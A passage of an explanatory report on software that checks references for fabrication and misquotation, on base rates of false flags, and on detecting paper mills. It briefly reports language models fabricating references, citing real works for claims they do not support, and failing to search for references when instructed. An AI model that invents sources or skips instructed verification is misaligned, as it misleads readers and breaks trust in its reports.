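Real manuscripts are also messier than CiteAudit's planted set, whose real references came from official, cleanly formatted records. GPT-5.2 flagged none of those 3,586 references but wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references from manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the real references in the planted set and 26% of those from manuscripts. Shi and colleagues found that such models did not reliably search for a reference even when instructed to, so these judgments may have had little basis in evidence.

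Replacing the language model in a reference checker can change how often the checker is wrong. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the final judgement. When Tong and colleagues reran CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna, recall fell from 95.1% to 77.3%. With a smaller model that anyone can download, recall fell to 47.5% and precision to 36.9%. Buyers therefore need to know which model produced the advertised figures and whether the product still uses it.

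The definition of a bad reference varies too. Tong and colleagues reviewed 423 of the references labeled fake in CiteAudit's set and traced 252 to real works. In 185 of these, only the authors were wrong. A high score on this set therefore largely reflects skill at finding wrong authors, which is useful but different from finding works that don't exist. Kim and colleagues rescored their results under different definitions and found that the choice of definition changes which checker ranks first.

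The *Lancet* audit's 91% comes from three reviewers who judged 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them. They reached only moderate agreement, which suggests that some cases are hard even for people. The audit wrongly flagged only about 364 of 97.1 million references, but it did so by using filters so strict that they probably discarded many fabrications too. A journal editor who wants to catch false references before publication would need a less strict filter, which would produce many more false alarms.

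### What happens when fabricated references are rare

Most references are real, so a checker has many more chances to flag a real reference by mistake than to catch a fabricated one. Suppose a publisher checks 40,000 references, about as many as 1,000 papers contain. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in biomedical journals are fabricated. At that rate, 108 of the publisher's references would be fabricated and 39,892 would be real.

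A checker with 95% recall finds 103 of the 108 fabricated references. If it also wrongly flags 1% of real references, it produces 399 false flags. Only 103 of its 502 flags, or about one in five, are then correct, even though both of its error rates are low. At the rates Badalova and Mayr measured for Hallucinator, about 95 of 15,800 flags would be correct, or one in 167.

| Checker | Fabricated references found (of 108) | Real references flagged (of 39,892) | Share of flags that are right |
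|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker, 95% recall and 1% false positives | 103 | 399 | 20% |
| CiteAnchor, on its developers' figures | 87 | 746 | 10% |
| Best combination in HALLMARK | 107 | 1,476 | 7% |
| CiteAudit, on its developers' figures for real manuscripts | 103 | 2,057 | 5% |
| Hallucinator, on the GESIS figures | 95 | 15,732 | 0.6% |

These are rough projections, because each tool's error rates come from different documents and a broader class of bad references. Some flags on real works would also point to mistakes an author would want to correct, such as a wrong DOI. The GESIS test was small, but even at the lowest plausible false-positive rate for Hallucinator, 29%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would correctly identify a fabricated reference.

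The results at ICLR 2026 seem to have been much like those of the imaginary checker. GPTZero's software flagged about 9,000 of some 700,000 citations for a manual check. *Source or It Didn't Happen* includes 807 fabricated references from 647 rejected ICLR submissions. If those are all the confirmed cases, about one flag in eleven was right, and the software wrongly flagged about 1.2% of real references. There may have been more confirmed cases, in which case a larger share of the flags was right.

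In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 47% of real references from manuscripts. They were evaluating a rival to their own tool, but bias is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. GPTZero probably applied a stricter standard at ICLR before reporting references to the organisers.

A checker's flags are much more likely to be right when someone already has reason to suspect a document. At least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy were fabricated. The imaginary checker would find nearly all of them and raise perhaps one false alarm, so about nine flags in ten would be right. With error rates like Hallucinator's, it would find five and raise about 24 false alarms. One official could still check those roughly 29 flags in an afternoon, whereas nearly 16,000 flags would overwhelm a journal's staff.

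A publisher can gain some of this advantage by starting with the papers that have the most flags. Extraction errors and database gaps do not usually produce many false alarms in one paper, but an author who pasted in one fabricated reference may well have pasted in others. Sakai and colleagues checked their 2,950 flagged conference papers by hand and found at least one fabricated reference in 5% of those with a single flag, 41% of those with three, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

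Checking the papers with the most flags first is a good use of limited time. But a publisher that stopped after those with three or more flags would miss two thirds of the affected papers, which had only one or two.

### Laws, web pages, agency reports and other languages

None of the tests in the tables used a government report. Error rates on policy documents are probably higher, because these documents cite many sources that scholarly databases were never meant to cover.

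Grey literature, such as web pages, software and reports, is the largest difficulty. It made up under 4% of the references in the corrected audit's surveys of AI research, but about a quarter of the references that needed a human decision. In a welfare review or a cybersecurity survey, it can be most of the reference list. Cases like the water authority's report would then be the norm, and a tool that treats "not found" as suspicious would flag many real sources.

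Laws and court judgments have to be checked against different registers from scholarly papers. Badalova and Mayr list the main databases behind each of the five tools, none of which is a register of legislation or case law. A citation to a law also has different parts, such as a jurisdiction, an act and a section number, so software that looks for an author and a journal will split it wrongly. Deloitte's report on Australian welfare compliance attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. A scholarly checker would either have skipped the judgment or flagged it along with every other ruling and law in the report, so an official would have learned nothing from either result.

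Web pages change or disappear, so a broken link is weak evidence that a reference was fabricated, and a working link may show different text from what the writer saw. When RefChecker finds a broken link, it searches the web for the reference. This is reasonable for a recent paper, but for an older policy report it would mean searching for a large share of the footnotes.

A real source in another language can get a low matching score. An English-language report might cite a Swedish government inquiry by a translated title. If the database has the inquiry, it holds the Swedish title, and a character-by-character comparison of the two gives a score near zero. Comparing authors may not help, because converting names from another alphabet can change their spelling. Zhao and colleagues name non-English journals and media outlets among the sources that cause false positives and often require a manual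 check. A government that cites local research in its own language would therefore get more false alarms than one that cites English-language journals.

Both large audits left such material out. The *Lancet* team describes the references it excluded as mostly websites, books and grey literature. Excluding them is a fair way to avoid false alarms when measuring a trend, but a check of an ENISA threat survey that did the same would miss the footnotes that failed, which cited web pages.

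Software checks references better when it first identifies the type of source and then applies a suitable test. CiteAnchor does this for papers, books and web resources. For a web page, it follows the address and compares the page's title and any named organisation, without penalising a missing author. Without these separate rules, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped by 8.0 points. The approach seems suitable for policy documents, but the evidence for it comes from research papers. Of the 423 references that Tong and colleagues reviewed, only 31 were to web resources, including technical reports, and four were to books.

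An agency could extend the idea by checking cited laws against the official register and asking the drafter for a copy of any report it can't find online. The software should label these items "not checked" until someone has checked them. The corrected audit keeps that label separate from "not found", and officials need the distinction because an unchecked item still has to be looked up, while one that was not found may justify a question to the author. None of these tools is designed to test whether a source supports the text that cites it.

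### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text, such as Pangram, estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a passage. They do not look anything up. Badalova and Mayr rule out using these detectors to check references because the software can't establish whether a reference exists or whether its details are correct.

Whether a machine wrote a document's prose is often a poor guide to whether its references are real. A civil servant may write an entire report and then paste in references to three invented articles from a chatbot. A detector would correctly classify the prose as human but miss the false references. It may also flag a draft that a model has only polished, although the references are all real. Running the detector on the reference list alone would not help, because references follow such a strict template that real and invented ones have almost the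 same wording.

Zhao and colleagues found that, across many papers, signs of AI writing correlate with unmatched references. An AI-writing detector might therefore help an editor decide which papers to check first, but someone would still have to search for the cited works. Some companies, including GPTZero, sell both AI-writing detectors and reference checkers, so an agency should make sure that the product it buys looks references up.

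## Real references that do not support the claim

A reference can pass every existence check and still be useless because the cited work does not say what the writer claims. When the *Lancet* audit appeared, Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that it was "simplistic" and dealt with "low-hanging fruit". Hosseini thinks AI citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, are a bigger problem than fabrication, and that researchers are "far from being able to even detect them".

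Hosseini also objected that the audit treated all fabricated references alike. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, David Resnik and Hosseini distinguish references that function as data, which readers need to validate the findings, from the rest. If a systematic review reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug, and none of the five exists, the finding has no support. Most references have a lesser role, such as giving credit or background, and a false reference of this kind is poor scholarship but not misconduct.

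The criticism is partly fair. The *Lancet* team flagged 4,046 references, few enough for people to read the passages that cite them and judge how much depends on each. But the team reported a separate rate for review articles, which are the main case where Resnik and Hosseini think references serve as data. By the same reasoning, many references in a government assessment of published research would count as data.

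Resnik and Hosseini do not regard misusing a real work as misconduct. Their example is a writer who cites Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for a claim about ethical standards that Kuhn never made. This is compatible with Hosseini's complaint about the audit, because a single unsupported citation may deserve less blame than a fabricated one while unsupported citations as a whole do more damage.

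### The argument against relying on existence checks

The objection depends on five premises:

- A reference implies that a work exists and that it supports the text, as Topaz and colleagues write at the start of their own letter. An existence check tests only whether the work exists.
- Unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated references.
- They are harder to detect, because anyone who looks up the reference finds a real publication.
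- They do at least as much harm.
- Time spent on existence checks is time taken from claim checks.

If all five are true, institutions that check only whether references exist are addressing the easiest and least harmful fault. Zhao and colleagues, who did the other large audit, accept that unsupported citations are more common and harder to detect.

If a cited article is about something else entirely, the claim is as unsupported as it would be if the article did not exist. Misreading a real work can be more dangerous because it gives the claim the work's authority. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many later authors cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction.

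The premise about time is the weakest, because software does most of an existence check and a claim check has to start by finding the cited work anyway. The objection is therefore a good reason to check claims in addition to existence, rather than instead of it.

### How often authors misquote real sources

People misquoted sources long before chatbots. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

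The best measurement comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with their cited sources. It estimates that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, a writer referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

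Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in biomedical journals are fabricated. Even at that rate, fabrication is about one thirtieth as common as major misquotation. The comparison is rough because an author may cite the same reference several times. The error rate also varies so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. But these problems are too small to account for the gap.

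In an earlier paper, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the same two researchers estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Some of the older studies had counted references instead of individual statements, and when the researchers corrected for this, the 2015 estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement over the decades, so their later, lower figure does not mean that authors have become more careful. Nearly all the texts they covered predate ChatGPT, so the figures describe human error and don't show whether AI has added to it.

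Many misquotations are subtle. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a survey of how many focus groups published studies had used. The number ranged from 1 to 96, and the survey did not recommend any particular number. The researchers who conducted the survey later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had presented its description of practice as advice.

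### Whether papers with false references have other faults

Supporters of existence checks can rightly reply that a fabricated reference is easy to prove. A title search usually settles whether a work exists, whereas an author can argue at length about whether a passage supports a sentence. Supporters can also argue that a fabricated reference may show that nobody checked the rest of the document, but that claim needs evidence.

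The best evidence so far comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a much higher rate of fabricated references in the manuscripts arXiv rejected than in those it accepted. Moderators must have rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons, so fabricated references and other faults seem to occur together. However, the comparison doesn't identify the other faults, and inexperienced authors may be more likely both to submit unsuitable papers and to trust a chatbot.

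Problems with references also cluster in the same papers. The corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* found 13 fabricated references in 50 AI survey papers, 11 of them in two papers. One of the two also had the most real works with a faulty identifier, six of 41. The other supplied 3.6% of all references but 8.7% (24 of 277) of those whose titles only partly matched a record. Up to seven of those 24 were among the 11 fabricated references, however, and two papers are too few to support a general rule.

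*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covers a different fault, citing work that a journal has retracted. Among papers other than reviews, journals later retracted 0.036% of those that cited no retracted work and 0.35% of those that cited one retracted paper. Within the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for papers that cited retracted work. A bad reference can therefore be a warning about the whole paper, but a weak one, since more than 99% of the papers with one retracted reference were not retracted.

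None of these studies tested whether papers with a fabricated reference also contain more unsupported citations. Some documents have both faults, including the health department's grant notices on teen pregnancy and the US children's health assessment. But those documents drew attention because they were bad, so they can't show whether the two faults usually occur together. A fair test would match papers that have one fabricated reference with papers from the same journals that have none, and check the remaining citations in both groups by hand.

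Until someone does this, a fabricated reference is a good reason to read a paper more closely but not proof that its other citations are wrong. An editor could use the existence check to choose which papers get a claim check.

### How software checks a claim

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that performs a complete claim check. As an invented example, suppose a report cites a 2019 article by Lindqvist and Osei for the statement that drained peat loses no nitrate, when they measured a large loss. The tool finds the sentence by its citation marker. If the sentence cites several works, a language model matches each part of the sentence to its reference. The tool then looks up the article in bibliographic databases and tries to download a free copy.

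Next, a language model reads the article and selects the passages relevant to the statement. It labels the statement "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information", and writes a short explanation. In this example, it should find the measured loss and choose "not supported". A reviewer can click through to the passage and overrule the label.

Paywalls are the most obvious obstacle to checking whether a reference supports a claim. Mocan and colleagues tried to retrieve 992 references from 23 papers and obtained the full text of 57.6%. The share was 86% in computer science but 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 works they could not obtain, 231 had no free copy anywhere. Some downloads were the wrong article, which could make a sound citation look unsupported.

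Finding the right passage is difficult too. The tool placed a relevant passage among its top three choices for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68% when it searched whole papers. On one set of 100 biomedical citations, the model judged 73% correctly when the researchers gave it the right passages and 64% when it used passages the tool found.

The table shows the best results from three recent studies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

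| Test | Citations | Passage supplied? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, right or wrong | 1,453, mostly in machine learning; annotators wrote the errors | Yes | 97% macro-F1 |
| Liu and colleagues, type of error | The same | Yes | 60% macro-F1 |
| Mocan and colleagues, biomedical set | 100 | Yes | 73% accuracy |
| Mocan and colleagues, biomedical set | The same | No | 64% accuracy |
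| Mocan and colleagues, whole manuscripts | 145 from eight manuscripts | No | 71% accuracy |
| He and colleagues, three levels of accuracy | 144 from library and information science, with naturally occurring errors | No | 69% macro-F1 |

Software performs much worse when it has to find the evidence itself and the errors are real, so the 97% is a poor guide to what a journal could expect. Accuracy can also mislead. If one citation in six is wrong, as in medicine, a program that approved every citation would be 83% accurate and find no errors.

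He et al. improved their best score from 60% to 69% by having a language model rewrite each claim first. The model removes anything the cited paper isn't meant to support and separates combined statements. Even when people prepared both the claims and the evidence, the best score was only 75%, so retrieval is not the only difficulty.

Partial support causes much of the remaining trouble. A source may support a claim about adults when the text refers to everyone, or support only half of a sentence. On a biomedical test set, Mocan and colleagues' tool scored 72% when they counted "partially supported" as support and 32% when they counted it as insufficient information. In their own test on manuscripts, the tool chose "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims that the human annotator had marked "supported". A typical manuscript in their trials contained about 60 claims, so at that rate a reviewer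 would have to dismiss around a dozen unnecessary flags per paper.

Software detects irrelevant citations much better than overstated ones. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the models' F1 scores were between 0.92 and 0.99 for passages containing nothing to support the claim, but no higher than 0.43 for passages that supported part of it. The models also tended to silently correct a wrong name or an odd phrase before judging the citation, so they missed the error. Hosseini is therefore too pessimistic about detecting irrelevant citations, but about right on overstated ones.

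He and colleagues recommend prioritizing citations that support central conclusions, numerical findings and choices of method, and having experts review what the software flags. This applies the distinction between references that function as data and those that don't.

### Replacing false references with irrelevant ones

Existence checks could also lead authors to replace fabricated references with real ones that do not support their claims. Suppose an author runs a free checker before submitting a paper and learns that two of its 40 references do not exist. The author might look for evidence, find none and remove the claims. But the author might instead ask a chatbot for two real articles on the same subject and cite them without reading them, and all 40 references would then pass the check.

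Nobody seems to have measured how often authors do this, but it is easy to imagine. The surgical paper that Jessica Waite reported went through two replacement reference lists with no change to its claims. Search tools also make real references easy to find. Tay tested dedicated academic search tools on 100 references and concluded that they almost never invent a source but still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support.

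A tool that finds a real article may use very little of its text. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model received 400 characters of each source it retrieved, and the sources supported 45% of the claims it cited them for. With 1,500 characters, the share rose to 58%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can give users false confidence in citations that do not support the claim.

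Replacing fabricated references with real but irrelevant ones would hardly change how many statements lack support, because the fabricated references supported nothing either. If authors did this for every fabricated reference in biomedical journals, the rate of major misquotation would rise from 8.0% to roughly 8.3%. The larger problem would be that an editor could no longer tell from a title search that the author had not read the sources. Audits like Zhao and colleagues' would also record an improvement although the papers were no better supported, and real researchers would gain citations they hadn't earned.

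A crude replacement is fairly easy to catch with a claim check. Liu and colleagues give the example of a paper that cited a study of moth mating for the use of organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs had attached the moth study to thousands of unrelated papers. Software could recognise such a mismatch from the abstract, which is usually free even when the article is not. A chatbot would probably suggest an article on the right subject that never addresses the claim, which is harder to catch.

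A journal that runs the existence check itself can keep the original reference list and see which entries the author changes. It could then ask the author for the passage in each replacement that supports the claim, and an editor could read two passages in a few minutes. If authors run the check privately, the editor sees only the corrected list and has no reason to check those two references more closely than the other 38.

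## Whether reference checks help to detect paper mills

The evidence suggests that fabricated references are rarely a reliable sign of a paper mill. Mills have a stronger reason than careless authors to run a free checker and replace fabricated references with real ones, because they earn money only if their papers get past editors. A reliable sign would be very useful to publishers, because mills can do them more harm than careless authors can. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 articles and closed 19 journals in its former Hindawi division.

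### What mills sell and what they leave behind

A paper mill may sell a whole manuscript to a group of authors or sell single places in the author list, before or after a journal accepts the paper. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* mentions one mill whose 450 known publications named more than 800 scholars from 300 universities. *How to fight fake papers* says the price depends on the position in the author list and the journal's impact factor. The first and last places cost the most, and *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* adds that the price rises further once a journal has accepted the article.

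Some sellers guarantee publication. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, followed ARDA, a company whose website lists journals where it can place a client's article. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a large index of journals, dropped several of them, ARDA removed them from its list and added others. Some of the listed journals published work far outside their subject, including an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care.

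Paper mills leave traces of mass production because they reuse material. They write from templates, changing only the gene or the type of cancer, and they reuse images. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* describes how an image checker at a biomedical publisher noticed that Western blots (images from a standard protein test) in unrelated manuscripts had identical backgrounds. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 articles through 4,188 reports of shared images. Articles that shared images tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers, as one would expect if a mill placed them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these articles.

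Disguising copied text also leaves traces. Paraphrasing software replaces standard terms with odd substitutes that researchers call "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

Reference lists can also reveal citations that a mill has sold. In *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*, Kim Eggleton (2026), who heads research integrity at IOP Publishing, reports that mills now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. Eggleton explains that a mill can put these into its own articles or get dishonest editors and reviewers to insert them into other people's articles. The cited works are real but may have nothing to do with the article.

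Paper mills need people who cooperate with them, and whose connections may show up in publication records. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25% of the journal's editors. They had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that imbalance was inevitable, because handling many retracted articles was one of the grounds for suspicion. However, 25 of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, and one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to each other.

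### Tools that look for these traces

Nobody can look up whether a paper came from a mill the way they can look up a title, so developers have to test their tools on papers that journals have retracted or that volunteers have listed as suspect. The resulting error rates are only as reliable as those labels.

The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac helped to build, searches published papers for known tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Few people would write such a phrase by accident, although an author with poor translation software might. The phrase search can't find a mill paper written in fluent English. Another of the website's tests, called "clay feet", finds papers that cite retracted work.

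*Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) describes a different method, which looks for co-authorship patterns that result from selling authorship. Researchers connected to the networks it found were also connected to 37% of the papers that the Screener had identified through tortured phrases and clay feet. This overlap supports both methods, but it isn't an error rate for either, because some of the other 63% may come from mills whose networks the co-authorship method missed.

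Papermill Alarm, from the company Clear Skies, compares a paper's wording with that of known mill papers. It can therefore screen a manuscript before publication, but it will be weakest against a mill that has just written a new template. A publisher that wants to know the tool's error rate should test it on its own recent submissions.

Clear Skies is also a supplier to the Integrity Hub, a shared screening system run by STM, the publishers' trade association. The Hub combines 20 tools and also checks whether authors have sent the same manuscript to several publishers at once, as mills often do to save time. No publisher could discover this from its own submissions alone.

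More than 50 publishers use the Hub, and STM (2026) reports that they screen 200,000 papers a month and intercept about 1,000, or one in 200, for suspected mill activity. STM gave the same number of interceptions when the Hub was screening 125,000 papers a month, so either the share has fallen or the count is out of date. Interceptions are not confirmed cases, and the figures do not show how many mill papers got through, though the number is probably large. An analysis of submissions to six publishers found that between 2% and 46% were suspect, depending on the journal. At 2%, 200,000 papers would include 4,000 suspect ones, four times as many as publishers intercept through the Hub. Publishers may catch others with their own tools.

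Tools for finding irrelevant references, such as Springer Nature's, come closest to detecting sold citations. Two editors could reasonably disagree about whether a cited work is relevant to a paper, so an error rate would mean little without the standard used to judge relevance. Eggleton points out that a reference that looks irrelevant may concern a related method or have a misleading title. In a small field, frequent self-citation may be normal. An honest author may also have added a pointless reference because a reviewer insisted on it.

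### The cancer classifier

The best-documented test of mill detection comes from cancer research. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a language model that can classify texts, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as mill products. For comparison, they used 2,202 papers that were probably genuine, chosen from four leading journals, from Norway, Sweden and Finland, and from highly cited work in Taiwan. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the scores.

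The team set aside part of this collection for testing, then ran a second test on papers that volunteers had listed as suspect because of manipulated images.

| Test | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted mill papers and comparison papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Papers listed by image experts and comparison papers | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

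The model also flagged about 72% of 873 cancer papers that other researchers had criticised for wrong cell lines or gene sequences. It had no information about those errors, so this overlap is good evidence that it does more than reproduce one list-maker's choices.

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share of papers flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022.

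A flag is not proof. The team calculates that about 30% of flags would be false if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. Their test results allow a wider range. If *p* is the true share of mill papers and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share flagged should be:

0.0987 = 0.87*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With the 4.4% false-positive rate from the first test, *p* is about 7% and 41% of the flags are false. With the second test's rate of 0.9%, *p* is about 10% and 8% of the flags are false. The model would therefore have wrongly flagged between 21,000 and 107,000 papers.

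Even this range is valid only if ordinary genuine papers resemble the comparison papers, and they may not. The model flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Mills do sell heavily in China, but the model may also have learned to recognise how Chinese authors write. Scancar and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that 90% of the papers it missed came from China, compared with only 47% of the test papers.

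That comparison is weaker than it looks. Half of the test papers were mill papers, and the other half seems to have contained very few papers from mainland China. Nearly all the Chinese papers must therefore have been mill papers, and they made up roughly 90% of the mill half. If the model missed mill papers from every country equally often, about 90% of the misses would still be Chinese. Only a test on many genuine papers by ordinary Chinese research groups could show whether the model treats them fairly, and the team itself suggests verifying more such papers.

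### How much organised fraud there is

Estimates of how many papers come from mills differ mainly because some count only exposed papers and others try to include undetected ones. Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from mills. The number of suspected papers had doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific publications doubled every 15 years.

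The New York Times (2025) reports that the same team's statistical model puts the true number of mill papers at perhaps 100 times the 32,786 identified, which would be over three million. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of just over 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years, with a prevalence of about 3% in biology and medicine. These totals are so far apart that the extent of undetected fraud remains largely unknown.

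In Chemistry World's *Uncovering the fraudsters and their schemes responsible for polluting the scientific literature*, Richardson describes a scenario in which more than half of each year's studies are fraudulent within a decade. The arithmetic holds if the growth continues, since at the measured rates the fraudulent share would double about every 1.7 years and rise from 3% to half in about seven years. But the measured growth may partly reflect volunteers looking harder, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. The number of cancer papers that the classifier flagged also peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. The scenario is best read as a warning about the trend rather than a forecast, which would need evidence that the growth is continuing.

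### Whether a fabricated reference points to a mill

CIDRAP reports one case from the *Lancet* audit that looks like the work of a mill. In 2025 the same two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. That is about 1.4 per paper, the same as the average for all affected papers in the audit, so the number of fabricated references did not distinguish these papers from those of a careless author. They stood out because the same two names recurred and the subjects varied so widely.

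Topaz also noted that fabricated references were concentrated in the kind of journals where paper mills are active. According to Retraction Watch, one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. This is weak evidence of mills, because journals with lax review also attract careless authors.

Most of the other evidence suggests carelessness. The *Lancet* audit and Zhao and colleagues both found many papers with a few false references each, as one would expect if authors asked a chatbot for some extra sources. But a mill could produce the same pattern by having a chatbot fill gaps in an otherwise real list, so this evidence does not rule out mills.

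A high concentration of fabricated references in one paper does not prove that a mill was involved. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, seven of the 13 fabricated references came from a single AI survey with 336 references. One author who relied heavily on a chatbot could easily have produced them.

The number of suspected mill papers grew for years before ChatGPT, but the share of unmatched references in PubMed Central stayed level from 2020 to late 2022. If mills had routinely invented references, that share should have risen with their output. It began to rise only when chatbots became widely available, just as the number of flagged cancer papers was levelling off. Some mills did invent references, but most of their papers in those years probably cited real works.

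An existence check would find only a minority of mill papers, even on generous assumptions. The *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in 0.22% of papers from 2025. If mills produce 3% of biomedical papers and every affected paper came from a mill, the audit's check would have found at most about 7% of mill papers. The 1.6% from Naddaf and Quill's hand check, which covered all subjects, would raise that maximum to about half. The true figure must be well below these limits, because many of the affected authors were merely careless. Naddaf and Quill say it is unclear how much fabricated papers contribute to the problem.

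### Why mill papers can pass an existence check

A paper mill can check its references with the same free software a publisher uses. It can also copy references from real articles on the subject, which is less work than inventing them.

A mill that sells citations has to use real references. A customer who pays for 25 citations wants them to count towards a career, and databases can credit citations only to works that exist. Eggleton similarly points out that fabricated references benefit only the author who takes the shortcut. Mills also cite their own earlier papers, which are fraudulent but have genuine titles, journals and DOIs. Both kinds of reference would pass an existence check.

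The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a group of preprints with invented authors and real citations, almost the reverse of the usual chatbot error. Of 15 fake articles on SSRN, the site had removed 11 for "confirmed plagiarism". One researcher denied any involvement or benefit and said he had reported the preprints himself. Another difficulty is that the person who gains citations from a fake article may have had nothing to do with it.

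Mill papers may be gaining citations on a large scale. Journal Metrics (2026), summarising a study of 33,159 papers in 20 leading cancer journals, reports that 12.3% had features of mill papers and that these received about twice as many citations as the rest. Sold citations could explain part of this difference, and so could mills' preference for topics on which many people are publishing.

References can still help if publishers check something other than whether the cited works exist. A relevance check may find citations that someone has sold, and the clay-feet test finds papers that rely on retracted work. Both need the cited works to exist, so a publisher could run them once the existence check has found the records.

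### What combining signals gains

STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, describes a publisher that screens manuscripts at submission, after revision and before acceptance. The publisher checks the authors' identities, images, wording, references and the conduct of peer review. Repeating the checks makes sense because, after the first round, a dishonest reviewer can add citations or a mill can sell a place in the author list.

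Two tests are better than one if they make different errors. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, 300 of them from mills. A text classifier flags 87% of the mill papers and 4% of the others. A hypothetical image check flags half of the mill papers and 2% of the others. Suppose also that 5% of the mill papers and 1.5% of the others contain a fabricated reference, and that the three signs are independent within each group.

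| A paper is flagged by | Mill papers (of 300) | Honest papers (of 9,700) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 261 | 388 | 40% |
| Classifier and image check | 131 | 8 | 94% |
| Classifier and existence check | 13 | 6 | About 70% |

The image check removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses half of the mill papers the classifier found. A publisher could use it to decide which papers to investigate first. Requiring a fabricated reference as well makes the flags more reliable but misses 287 of the 300 mill papers. So the lack of a fabricated reference is no reason to clear a paper that other tests have flagged.

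Combining real tools will help less than the table suggests, because their mistakes overlap. Two text classifiers trained on the same retracted papers would probably flag many of the same honest authors, so their agreement would add little. A shared image or an identical manuscript at another publisher supports a classifier's flag much better, because it doesn't depend on how the author writes.

### Honest authors and false flags

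Suspecting an author of buying a paper is far more serious than querying a reference. An author can answer the query in minutes by sending a copy of the cited work, but would find it hard to prove that they wrote their own abstract. The burden also falls unevenly. If a journal investigated every cancer paper that Scancar and colleagues' model flagged, more than a third of authors from Chinese institutions would face questions, compared with one in fifty from American ones.

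Three journals are already trying the model on submissions. Editors do not reject a paper on the model's score alone, and people make the final decision using other tools as well. The journals do not tell authors about a flag, because mills could use that information to change their templates. This protects the tool, but it also prevents honest authors from disputing a flag. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the score secret and ask for evidence that a real researcher can supply, such as the original images or data.

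STM's interviewees considered false positives a problem that still needed work. Too many false positives exhaust the staff who have to examine them, and tired staff may start to trust the software.

An editor should not accuse an author of using a paper mill on the basis of a fabricated reference alone. The journal can deal with the false reference under its ordinary rules. If the paper also has copied images or an implausible group of authors, the editor has grounds for a wider investigation.

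### How mills adapt to language models

*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* notes that mills once paid people with doctorates to prepare their articles and now also have AI write them. Language models weaken two of the signs that detection tools rely on. A mill that can get fluent new text from a chatbot doesn't need the paraphrasing software that produces tortured phrases. It can also have the chatbot word each abstract differently, which makes a shared template harder to spot.

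Scancar and colleagues list three possible reasons why their model flagged fewer papers after 2022: mills were using new templates, publishers had begun to fight back, and PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. New templates would mean that the model is missing more mill papers than before. They note that adding newly confirmed cases to the training data could improve the model.

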